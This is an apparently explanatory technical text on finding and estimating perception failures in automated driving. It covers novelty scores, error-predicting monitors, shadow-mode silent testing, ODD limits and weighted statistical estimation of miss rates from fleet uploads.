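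Software can also compute novelty scores from summaries of driving instead of images. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) cut 100 hours of recorded test drives on European public roads into six-second windows. They described each window by features such as the relative change in speed, the weather, the road surface and the risk of collision.

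Their method builds on the isolation forest, which splits data at random values of random features until each item stands alone. Unusual items need fewer splits. If an item takes h splits on average, and c is the normal number for a sample of that size, its score is

s = 2^(−h/c).

For the samples of 256 windows used here, c is about 10.2, so a typical window scores 0.5 and one isolated after four splits scores 0.76. Le and colleagues used a deep version, which first passes the data through 50 small networks with random weights so that simple splits can isolate more complex patterns.

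The recordings were unlabelled, so the researchers wrote rules for probable anomalies, such as a large change of speed on a wet road. The rules matched 550 windows, about 2% of the dataset. Of the 100 windows that the deep forest scored highest, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. Some agreement is to be expected, because the rules use the same features as the forests. The researchers also report that 12 of 100 random windows matched, which is hard to reconcile with only 2% of the dataset matching. The video of the top-scoring windows is stronger evidence, because it showed real hazards, including sudden braking when the vehicle ahead changed lanes without signalling.

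Like a hard-braking trigger, the method could detect the missed lorry only from the driver's reaction. Braking from 120 km/h to a standstill would produce the largest possible relative change in speed.

### Inputs that look familiar but mean something else

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook introduction, distinguishes far-OOD inputs, which are very different from the training data and easy to detect, from near-OOD inputs, which are close to the training data and easy to confuse with it. Traffic lights lying on the back of a lorry are near-OOD because they look like the traffic lights in the training data but do not control traffic.

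*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to demonstrate the problem. When the network was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

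A better distance formula can't recover information that the features lack. Li and colleagues tested how far this limits larger networks by training a simple classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Even with these labels, the classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. Where the features did contain the right information, irrelevant differences often obscured it in the distance score. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar data. Directions that helped with one dataset also made detection worse on others.

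Published results can hide this weakness. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training detectors with artificial outliers, notes that many common benchmarks mainly test detectors on far-OOD inputs, such as pictures of bedrooms and towers for a network trained on animals and vehicles. A fleet trigger that mainly caught far-OOD inputs would upload many images of snowstorms but few of misleading traffic lights. Once engineers have some examples of a near-OOD case, they can train a dedicated classifier and send it to the fleet as a trigger, but they need another way to find the first examples.

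### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that safety monitors should be judged by whether they catch a model's wrong outputs, however familiar the input, because a model can be wrong about a familiar input and still be right about an unfamiliar one. The paper calls inputs that a particular model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope".

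It is hard to say at what point an input becomes unfamiliar. In one example, a set of small photographs was brightened in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image from the first brightening step onwards would discard more correct answers than wrong ones.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector using their knowledge of which images were familiar. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, some showing new classes and others altered by blur, brightness changes or deliberate attacks. In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images, and also rejected many correct answers.

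These were image-classification tests with a far higher share of novel inputs than a vehicle meets on the road, where the gap could be much wider. Suppose again that one frame in 100,000 is novel, and that a model fails on every novel frame and on 1% of familiar ones. In ten million frames it makes 100 errors on novel inputs and about 100,000 on familiar ones, so a perfect novelty detector would find only 0.1% of the errors. Engineers could still use those 100 frames to learn what the training data lack, but the detector would be a poor safety monitor on its own.

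A model's uncertainty also doesn't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong about a strange input, and that it can be right to be uncertain about a familiar one. For example, a distant figure at dusk might be a cyclist or a pedestrian, and more training data may not resolve the ambiguity.

Later work adopts the error-based view but keeps a role for novelty detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, recommend three complementary monitors: one for the operational design domain, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for model errors. They propose reserving the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. They argue that an alarm based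 on a network's internal features or outputs cannot show whether the input was strange or the network misread it. By that definition, softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores are error monitors.

### Predicting errors directly

Engineers who want to find errors can train a monitor on examples of them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an object detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and a poor match signals a likely miss. On ordinary photographs, it reached an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 52.5% to 54.3% for three OOD scores. On unfamiliar images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, it reached 80.3%, compared with 52.4% to 68.9% for the OOD scores.

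The comparison favours the new monitor, because it learned from labelled misses while the OOD scores learned only from images without them. A fairer test trained a simple classifier on the DINO features with the same labels. At a threshold meant to wrongly reject 5% of safe images, the detector found 69.1% of the people in the images this classifier accepted, 84.5% in those the new monitor accepted, and 64.3% with no monitor. In bad weather, the new monitor raised this share by less, from 66.1% to 71.4%. It also has to run DINO alongside the detector, although a car could reduce the extra computation by checking only some frames.

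On driving data, monitors trained to predict errors also beat novelty scores, but by a smaller margin. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) studied LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the lanes drawn were off by more than half a metre on average. Novelty scores predicted these failures with an AUROC of up to 72.9%. A monitor trained on failures reached 78.0% using the network's internal features, and another trained monitor did best, at 82.5%, using only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn.

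Outputs were also enough to monitor a planner called VAD. A monitor using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 92.4%, against 86.8% for one using internal features. Adding internal features to either output-based monitor did not clearly improve it. This suits a fleet because a small program can read the outputs without access to the network's inner layers. But the best lane monitor flagged a third of all frames at its chosen threshold, far too many to upload. The lane test also excluded frames in which no drawn lane matched a real one, so it provides little evidence about complete misses.

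*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that gives reasons for its alarms. It groups images by conditions such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast, and learns a rule for each group. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can partly belong to a group. On the BDD100K driving dataset, the monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable for the YOLOv5 object detector. One of the two covered dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. An engineer can use such a rule to request more recordings of the conditions it describes.

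About 41% of the test images contained a missed object, and the monitor caught only about 4% of those images. It caught none of the hazardous misses, which the study defined as failures to detect a stopped car ahead. It raised few false alarms, wrongly rejecting 3.2% of images in the hazard test, whereas a neural network that caught most of the hazardous misses wrongly rejected 77%. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor increases safety more than rival monitors do.

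Trained error predictors can also fail on OOD inputs, because they learn from past failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested a video classifier trained to recognise failures in recordings of car crashes. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms into one number, fell from 65.3% on familiar data to 25.2% on unfamiliar data. This drop is not inevitable, since a monitor that used categories of failure discovered in earlier recordings scored 71.4% and 77.9% respectively. Still, a fleet that uploaded only predicted errors could overlook kinds of failure missing from its predictor's training data. Reserving part of the upload allowance for inputs with high novelty scores would give engineers a chance to find some of these failures and add them to that data.

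## Running software silently, inside and outside its permitted conditions

Novelty scores and error predictors evaluate a network using its inputs, features and outputs. A car can also run a second driving program on the same sensor data and save data from the moments when that program would have driven differently. Engineers call this shadow mode or silent testing. The second program, called the candidate, is usually an unreleased version of the company's software. It isn't connected to the steering or brakes, so its mistakes don't endanger anyone.

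### The steps of a silent test

The car passes every camera frame and sensor reading to the candidate software as it arrives. The candidate processes the data as if it were driving, up to planning a path, and the car stores the candidate's outputs with time stamps. A program then compares those outputs with the driver's actions, the released software's outputs or another sensor's readings at the same moments. If the difference exceeds a threshold, a trigger saves the rolling buffer and both sets of compared data.

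The candidate software shares the car's computer with the software in use. If the candidate gets too little processing time, its outputs arrive late, and the log shows delays that would not occur after release.

Tesla ran its 2021 depth-and-velocity network this way, but the practice is older. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018, Tesla said it compared silent features with its Autopilot system and with how people drive. Tesla reported no test driving in autonomous mode on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year. It argued that billions of miles from customers' cars let it develop the system more efficiently than a few autonomous cars in a few places could.

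The software can be compared with either a human driver or an earlier automated system. In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021), either one controls the car while a virtual vehicle runs alongside. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt call this method Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, or VAAFO. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017) had already listed it as a way to collect data for safety assessments.

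### Scoring a disagreement

One simple score is the average distance between the path the candidate planned, p, and the path the car took, q, over T time steps:

D = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the driver brakes at 6 m/s² for an overturned lorry, while the candidate would have kept the car's speed constant. After t seconds, the car's actual position and its position under the candidate would differ by ½ × 6 × t², which is 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two.

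Distance alone doesn't show whether the difference was dangerous, because a driver who slows for a motorway exit also leaves the candidate's path. Engineers therefore add a measure of criticality, or how close the situation came to a crash. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, a car travelling at speed v must brake at

a = v² / 2d

to stop in time. At 30 m/s, a lorry 150 metres away requires 3 m/s². At 60 metres it requires 7.5 m/s², close to the most that a typical car can manage on a dry road. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, use a criticality index to trigger recordings. *Verification and validation*, a page on Wang's research website, describes an acceleration-based measure that also considers evasive manoeuvres, since a car that can't stop in time may still be able to steer around the lorry.

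A high score doesn't show who was wrong. The answer often lies in the seconds after the disagreement, as in these hypothetical clips.

| Disagreement | What happens next | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate reports an obstacle, but the driver continues | The car passes straight through the reported position | The candidate raised a false alarm |
| The candidate reports an empty lane, but the driver brakes hard | A lorry on its side comes into clear view | The candidate missed the lorry |
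| The candidate would continue, but the driver brakes hard | The car turns into a petrol station | Neither was wrong |
| The candidate would brake for a pedestrian, but the driver continues | The pedestrian jumps out of the way | The driver was wrong |

Comparing the silent software with the driver also reveals little about objects that didn't affect the driving. Comparing it with the released software covers every object, but two versions trained on mostly the same recordings may both miss the lorry. The log then contains no disagreement, so nobody reviews the clip.

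When the verdict is disputed, engineers can compare the candidate software with a model of a careful and competent driver by running both through the same simulated scenario. According to *Verification and validation*, the automated vehicle is to blame if it crashes where the model driver does not. The verdict then depends on how much skill the engineers gave the model driver.

Perception software can run silently without any planner. In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) used adversarial images to test an algorithm that detects lane markings. Their metrics identified the algorithm's corner cases. Because adversarial images are designed to cause mistakes, the test doesn't show how many failures the metrics would find in ordinary traffic.

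### Recording where the feature may not drive

A feature approved only for motorways must not steer a car through a city, but the same software can run silently there. City streets contain many situations that are rare on motorways. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) note that designers might overlook pedestrians and cyclists on motorways because the law bans them there. A carmaker that recorded only on motorways might wait years for enough examples of pedestrians and cyclists, but a fleet in a city could collect enough in a day.

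City driving also tests whether the software detects that it has left its ODD. If it performs well on some city roads, such as fast dual carriageways, the recordings suggest where the company could widen the ODD.

Some designs keep silent tests inside the ODD. The European Patent Office's patent *Vehicle Software Shadow Mode Testing* (2024) describes a system that collects the locations of past critical or challenging situations, keeps only those inside the candidate's ODD, and looks for them along the vehicle's possible routes. This concentrates testing on difficult places where the feature is permitted to drive, but it finds only places where someone has already had trouble.

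Extra recordings can also bring legal duties. In a 2019 article for the law firm Linklaters, Pauly wrote that a manufacturer must process any potentially safety-relevant data it has. On that view, a company could not ignore recorded failures on city streets just because the feature was meant for motorways. Pauly also suggested that a manufacturer's duty to monitor its products may help justify collecting the data under European privacy law, a justification an importer might lack.

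### From a parked van to the hard shoulder

Suppose candidate software for a motorway feature runs silently in 1,000 cars, which together drive 50,000 km a day in cities. In some clips, a pedestrian standing beside a parked van disappears from the software's output for 0.8 seconds. The images show the pedestrian in plain view throughout.

Engineers group the clips and find that the pedestrian is always within a metre of a stationary vehicle. The detector found the person in every frame, but the tracker, the program that links detections from one frame to the next, merged the person with the vehicle. Its programmers had added the merging rule to stop one long lorry from appearing as two vehicles.

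The rule ignores the type of road, so it also applies to someone who gets out of a broken-down car on the hard shoulder of a motorway. At 120 km/h, a car travels 27 metres in 0.8 seconds. To check, the engineers put a dummy beside a stopped car on a test track and drive towards it at motorway speed. The dummy disappears from the output, which confirms that the bug matters inside the ODD.

The city recordings save a lot of time. If the cars pass two such pedestrians per kilometre and the tracker loses one in 500, the fleet records a failure every 250 km, or 200 a day. Suppose that on motorways a car passes a person beside a stopped vehicle only once in 20,000 km. At the same failure rate, the tracker would lose one every 10 million km, and the same fleet, driving the same daily distance, would take an average of 200 days to record one case.

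### When a failure outside the ODD matters inside it

Motorway software is likely to fail in cities, and many of those failures are irrelevant to its performance on motorways. The candidate may not respond to a red traffic light because nobody designed it to. It may also mistake a mannequin in a shop window for a pedestrian, a situation that does not arise on motorways. Retraining the network to correct such errors could even make it worse at motorway tasks, such as detecting distant vehicles.

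A failure in the city reveals a bug that could also affect motorway driving if the same software and sensors handle both situations and the cause of the failure can also arise on the motorway. The merging rule meets both conditions. Engineers can confirm this by reading the code, but a neural network contains no such rule. If a network misses a cyclist in front of a brick wall, the cause might be the cyclist's clothing or the wall. The engineers need to test similar cyclists against motorway backgrounds to find out whether the network would miss them there too.

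Estimating how often the bug will appear is harder. Let c stand for the circumstances of an encounter, such as a person beside a stopped vehicle, 100 metres ahead, in daylight. The expected number of failures per kilometre on motorways is

Σ_c (motorway encounters with c per km) × P(failure | c).

City recordings can supply the probability of failure, provided that c includes everything that affects that probability and the same circumstances occur in both city and motorway driving. The number of encounters has to come from motorway driving. Wachenfeld makes the related point that road tests of the same distance can be more or less representative, depending on their routes and environmental conditions.

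In the example with the van, one important difference between the city and the motorway is distance. Most pedestrians in the city clips might be within 30 metres of the camera, while a car at 120 km/h needs more than 100 metres to react and stop. At that range the person and the vehicle are only a few pixels apart, so the tracker may merge them more often. If it loses one person in 50 instead of one in 500, there is one motorway failure every million kilometres, ten times as often as the city data suggested. The city clips are good evidence that the bug exists, but the engineers need tests at longer range to estimate its frequency.

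### Noticing an exit from the ODD

To test exit detection, engineers need to know when the car actually left its ODD. For a motorway feature, they can use a map to determine this. If the car leaves the motorway at 100 km/h and the candidate software reports the exit four seconds late, the feature would have driven 111 metres beyond its permitted road. Engineers can also find false exits in the log, which would make the feature hand back control unnecessarily.

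Weather and light are harder to check, partly because they combine. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), most researchers represent an ODD as a space with one dimension for each condition. If the limits allow moderate rain and allow dusk, they also allow moderate rain at dusk, even if the developers never tested the two together. Engineers can instead draw the boundary around the combinations of conditions in their recordings. This excludes untested combinations, including harmless ones that the fleet happens not to have recorded.

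A vehicle needs a separate perception system to detect some conditions. Subramanian and Büker's *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods* reviews ways to judge road conditions from camera images, so that a vehicle can recognise when weather has taken it out of its ODD. It identifies a lack of comprehensive datasets and class imbalance as obstacles. A monitor trained mostly on dry roads may therefore be least reliable on icy roads, where the car needs it.

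A monitor can also check the surrounding traffic. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, propose a catalogue of known situations, each written as a logical formula. A situation is novel if it satisfies none of the formulas, and the vehicle then records until it meets a known situation again. Experts review the recordings and add formulas for situations they have enough data on.

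In the example by Saxena and colleagues, the catalogue begins empty, so a simulated car on a two-lane highway records everything. The experts then add formulas for three situations, including one where the car is in the right lane and detects no other car in range. People can read and check the formulas, and the method needs no trained classifier. But if the car's perception misses an overturned lorry in the right lane, the scene satisfies the formula for an empty road, and the monitor classifies it as known.

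### Widening the ODD after release

The same kind of monitoring can suggest a new boundary. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, infer an ODD from a feature's behaviour after deployment. They judge whether the feature meets its requirements using "fuzzy behaviour oracles", in which a condition can apply partly. The method relates these judgements to understandable descriptions of the surroundings, then helps engineers write conditional rules. For example, a rule might permit lane changes in light rain only below a certain speed.

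Salvi and colleagues tested the method on a lane-change assistant and reported a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed deployment in a broader ODD. The figure therefore describes the range of conditions in which the feature could be used, not a reduction in errors. It also doesn't mean 55% more driving, because some conditions are rarer than others. For example, permission to change lanes in light snow might widen the ODD considerably but add only a few hours of use a year in a mild climate.

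An inferred ODD can also be too wide. The feature may succeed in a few hundred lane changes in the rain and still have a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000. Rare failures are especially easy to miss when the method has just started collecting data on a condition.

A lane-change assistant restricted to dry roads makes no lane changes in the rain, so there are none to learn from. Running it silently in the rain would show when it would have changed lanes, but not how the traffic behind would have reacted, because the car would stay in its lane.

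### When the silent software would have acted differently

The candidate software receives sensor data, but its decisions never affect what happens on the road. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) call this the open-loop problem in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*. If the software would have braked, turned or changed lanes when the real car did not, the recording from then on doesn't show what its decision would have led to.

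Running software silently limits tests of perception less than tests of planning, because a detector that misses a lorry in an image has made an error whatever the car does next. But the recording contains only views from the real car's path. If the candidate software had steered the car closer to the kerb, the cameras might have captured a parked bicycle from an angle that the recording lacks.

For planning, Wang transforms the coordinates of nearby objects to match the position of the virtual vehicle. Return to the driver who brakes for the lorry while the candidate would have continued. After two seconds, the virtual vehicle is 12 metres ahead of the real one. If the sensors place the lorry 50 metres from the real car, it is 38 metres from the virtual vehicle. In general, when both vehicles face the same way,

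position relative to virtual vehicle = position relative to real car − (virtual position − real position).

The transformation can't reveal an object that the real car's sensors could not detect. It also leaves other drivers' behaviour unchanged. If the car behind braked only because the real car did, it will still brake in the transformed recording, even if the virtual vehicle never slows.

These errors grow as the two vehicles move apart, so Wang has the software discard each virtual vehicle after a set lifetime and start new ones at a regular interval, called the birth cycle. With a lifetime of five seconds and a new vehicle every second, five would run at once. If a virtual vehicle's acceleration differs from the real car's by 1 m/s², they are 12.5 metres apart after five seconds and 50 metres apart after ten. A short lifetime keeps the recorded traffic relevant, but it can end the test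 before a slowly developing danger appears.

Wang and colleagues also ran several virtual vehicles with different starting states in field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road. One recorded crossing could test several possible approaches. They found that this revealed unknown unsafe scenarios, particularly ones prone to false detections. An earlier demonstration by Wang, Storms and Winner used two simulated cases and one real one. Both studies show that the method can find dangerous scenarios, but neither is large enough to show what share it would find across a fleet.

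### Resimulating the traffic

Engineers can also let the surrounding traffic react in simulation. Koenig and colleagues propose doing this in four steps. First, software combines the sensor data into a model of the scene, using later measurements to improve earlier ones. Second, it uses the recording to identify what each nearby driver intended to do. Third, the simulation starts from the real scene, and simulated drivers with those intentions react to the candidate's decisions. Finally, engineers look for the candidate's errors and count the distance it drove safely.

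Suppose the candidate software would have pulled into the left lane, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling 10 m/s faster. The approaching driver had no reason to slow down in the recording, so replaying it unchanged produces a collision after three seconds. A simulated driver could prevent the collision by braking, but the outcome depends on the assumed reaction time.

| Reaction time | Remaining gap | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
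|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2.5 seconds | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

Most cars cannot reach the last value. The candidate's lane change could therefore look merely rude in simulation if the other driver is attentive, but lethal if that driver is distracted. Engineers can repeat the simulation with many reaction times, but they need data on real drivers to know how likely each one is. Koenig and colleagues presented results for only two parts of this process, identifying intentions and assessing criticality.

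Resimulation may also leave out perception. If the simulator gives the planner a perfect list of objects, the test cannot show whether the detector would have seen the approaching car from its new position. To include the detector, engineers have to generate new sensor images, and any difference from real images can cause errors.

Some questions therefore remain open until the software controls a car. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, say that a company needs a safety argument for giving the software control, and note that Tesla had provided no further information about its own. Even then, using a human safety driver brings back part of the counterfactual problem. Wachenfeld points out that when a test driver intervenes to prevent a crash, engineers have to estimate afterwards how severe it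 would have been.

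## Treating fleet driving as a statistical population

One clip can show that a bug exists, as with the tracker that merged a pedestrian with a parked van, but it can't show how often the bug occurs. To estimate that, engineers need to define a statistical population, meaning all the driving their claim covers, and know how their sample relates to it. A fleet can supply a far larger sample than test cars can, but a large sample can still be biased, and triggers select clips in a heavily biased way.

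### What to fix before counting

The claim that a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 is incomplete without a place, a period and a set of conditions. A company might define its population as all driving by one car model on German motorways in 2026. *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen* (Hosten, Tenbrock and colleagues, 2024), a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, starts its sampling plan with limits of this kind. It then divides the roads and the period into elements small enough that influences such as curves, traffic density and weather vary little within each one. Observers randomly select which elements to observe and extrapolate from what they record.

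The miss rate also depends on whether engineers count frames, pedestrians or trips. Suppose a car passes 50 pedestrians on one trip, and each is in view for 100 frames. The detector misses one pedestrian in all 100 frames and each of the other 49 in two frames. It has then missed about 4% of the pedestrians' appearances in frames and completely missed 2% of the pedestrians. Since the only trip included a complete miss, the rate per trip is 100%. For safety, the most useful unit is usually the encounter, meaning one pedestrian passed by the car, because a planner can tolerate two missing frames but not a pedestrian who is never detected. Engineers still have to decide when a late detection counts as a miss, for instance when the car can no longer stop in time.

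The sampling rule has to give every unit a known, nonzero chance of selection. This is difficult when the units are encounters, because a car can't list the pedestrians it failed to detect. Cars can instead save clips from random moments of driving, and engineers can count the pedestrians after people label the clips. The units that the rule can reach make up the sampling frame, which is usually smaller than the population. The frame leaves out cars that have no data connection or whose owners refuse to share recordings.

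Misses counted under one software version also don't describe the next. In the American Statistical Association's *Exploring the Impact of Statistics in Automated Driving Systems*, Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, points out that every new version essentially puts a new system on the road. If engineers have kept the raw sensor data, they can run the new perception software on the same clips instead of starting again.

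Mixed hardware causes a similar difficulty. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) defines a fleet-wide score as an average over identical vehicles, but a real fleet often mixes several generations of camera, and each generation needs its own estimate. The review also found no common method for testing perception in the real world. Two companies' miss rates may therefore differ only because the companies chose different units or populations.

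### Correcting for the trigger

Suppose a fleet has 10 million encounters with pedestrians. A trigger fires in 100,000 of them, and the cars upload clips of all 100,000. The cars also upload clips of a random 1% of the other 9.9 million. People label every uploaded clip, and we assume for now that their labels are correct.

| | Encounters | Uploaded | Misses found | Estimated misses in the population |
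|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fired** | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| **No trigger** | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 9 | 900 |
| **Total** | 10,000,000 | 199,000 | 509 | 1,400 |

Pooling the uploads gives 509 misses in 199,000 encounters, or 0.26%. That is about 18 times too high, because triggered encounters make up half of the uploads but only 1% of the population. To correct this, engineers divide each observed miss by π, the probability that the car would upload that encounter:

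estimated misses = Σ 1/π = 500/1 + 9/0.01 = 1,400.

Each miss in the random sample stands for 100 in the population. The estimated miss rate is then 1,400 in 10 million, or 0.014%. Statisticians call this weighted estimator the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) uses it to evaluate machine-learning models when only some of the data have labels.

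About 900 of the 1,400 misses, nearly two-thirds, never fired a trigger. If the company had uploaded only triggered clips, it would not have known about those misses.

The figure of 900 depends on just nine clips. If misses occur independently, the usual 95% interval for a count of nine runs from about 4 to 17. The number of untriggered misses could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700, and the overall miss rate from 0.009% to 0.022%. If the random sample had contained no misses, engineers could only have set an upper limit on the number in the population.

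The weights depend on how the car selected a clip, so they remain valid when engineers run a new detector on that clip. But no weight can correct for a selection probability of zero. If cars never upload recordings from a country, the estimate doesn't cover that country.

Hosten and colleagues tried the same weighting on lane changes that drones had filmed above German motorways. A drone films only a short stretch of road, so its footage can cut off the beginning or end of a lane change. They therefore weighted each lane change by the inverse of its probability of capture. The weighted frequencies stayed similar when they varied the sideways speed used to define a lane change. This result is encouraging, but it tests the method on only one manoeuvre.

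*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo estimates the rate of events such as collisions or unnecessary slowing. Algorithms search driving logs for candidate events, and human reviewers check a random sample of them. Each tier of reviewers rejects clear false alarms and passes the rest to a more expert tier. Suppose the first tier reviews 200 of 1,000 candidates and passes on 50, and the second reviews 25 of those and confirms five. Each confirmed event then gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, so the estimate is 50 events. This weighting lets Waymo calculate an unbiased rate before the reviewers have finished.

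To keep the mathematics simple, the Waymo paper assumes that the algorithms find every real event. Making the same assumption about the trigger in the pedestrian example would leave out 900 of the 1,400 misses. The assumption is more reasonable for a collision, which usually shows up in the car's motion data, than for a pedestrian whom the software never detected. The paper also notes that the most important kinds of event typically have fewer than about ten cases, so an estimate that depends on nine clips is not unusual.

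### Sharing uploads between strata

The triggered and untriggered encounters in the example are strata, groups that engineers sample separately. Engineers can also form strata by weather, light or type of road, so that a random sample doesn't leave out a rare condition. If sharp curves make up 0.5% of the possible locations, a random sample of 100 locations has a 61% chance of including none. Reserving ten of the 100 spots in the sample for sharp curves guarantees some coverage, and the weights then correct for sampling sharp curves more often than they occur.

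A common rule for dividing a fixed number of uploads is Neyman allocation. It makes the sample from each stratum proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of encounters in the stratum and p is its miss rate. Large strata and those with more variable results get more of the sample. In the pedestrian example, the rule would assign about 185,000 of the 199,000 uploads to untriggered encounters and only 14,000 to triggered ones. The random sample would then contain about 17 misses instead of nine, and the standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 300 misses to 225.

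Under this rule, however, engineers would find only about 70 of the 500 triggered misses. Triggered clips are the easiest source of failures to study and fix, so a company that wants both a good estimate and a long list of bugs may reasonably depart from the rule. The company also has to guess each miss rate before applying the rule, perhaps from a small pilot sample.

### How many frames a clip is worth

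A ten-second clip at 36 frames a second has 360 frames, but they don't provide 360 independent tests. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. For n frames in clips of m frames each, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between results within a clip. If r is 0, every frame counts in full. If r is 1, each clip counts as one observation. The table shows the result for 1,000 clips, or 360,000 frames.

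| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,756 |
| 0.5 | 1,994 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 |

Labelling every frame is therefore a poor use of money. With a correlation of 0.5, labelling ten frames from each clip gives an effective sample of 1,818, which is 91% of the effective sample from labelling every frame, with one thirty-sixth of the labels. Evenly spaced frames should do slightly better, because frames further apart usually have less in common.

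*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to families of similar prompts for AI models and warns that it only approximates the variance. So putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials gives a rough answer. A more careful analysis models the miss rate as varying from clip to clip.

Engineers can also measure the uncertainty without choosing a value for r. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a collision monitor on 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes in the nuScenes driving dataset. They repeatedly drew whole scenes at random and recalculated the monitor's score each time. Drawing individual frames would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

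Clips can also be related to one another. If 1,000 commuters pass the same badly lit crossing, their clips are mostly evidence about that one crossing. The interval of 4 to 17 in the pedestrian example is based on the assumption that the nine misses were unrelated. If three of them happened at the same crossing on the same evening, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Why years of collection help

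Cars in the same region share the same weather, so a larger fleet doesn't substitute for collecting data over more years. If a particular kind of snowstorm hits a region in one winter out of five, a single winter has a 20% chance of containing one, however large the fleet is. Five winters have a 67% chance, but even then the fleet may have saved many clips of only one or two storms. Low sun also takes time to capture, because it lines up with a given street on only a few days a year.

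Some conditions don't exist when collection starts. Lorries with new shapes and new kinds of light vehicle appear later, as electric scooters did. Abrecht and colleagues add changes in fashion and the ageing of sensors. A fleet can't show how a new camera model performs after five years of stone chips and vibration until some of those cameras are five years old.

Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes. Suppose a detector misses 0.01% of pedestrians and 0.2% of scooter riders. If scooter riders grow from 1% to 5% of encounters, the overall miss rate rises from about 0.012% to 0.02%, even though the software and the miss rate for each group stay the same. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each group's miss rate by its current share of encounters, as they do when applying city results to motorways.

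A small random sample from recent months can supply each group's share, while years of recordings supply enough cases to estimate each group's miss rate. This works only if the miss rate within each group has stayed the same. If scooters have become faster, old recordings of their riders may give the wrong miss rate.

The same calculation can adjust for differences between today's customers and future users. People who buy an expensive car with driver assistance may live in different places from people who will hail a driverless taxi, and many of them probably switch the feature on when driving is easy. If motorways make up 80% of the feature's use but only 20% of the taxis' driving, engineers can give motorway data a weight of 20% and data from other roads 80%.

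They can't add trips that nobody has recorded. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told the American Statistical Association that self-driving vehicles could serve older people who don't drive or don't want to. These people might travel to hospitals and day centres, but the company has no recordings of them driving there, and other customers may seldom go. The company would need to record in those places before it could claim that its miss rate applied there.

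### Test clips that leak into training

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) uses the term "data flywheel" for loops like the one Tesla ran in 2021, in which engineers retrain a model on its own corrected mistakes. The loop improves the software, but it can make estimates of its performance unreliable.

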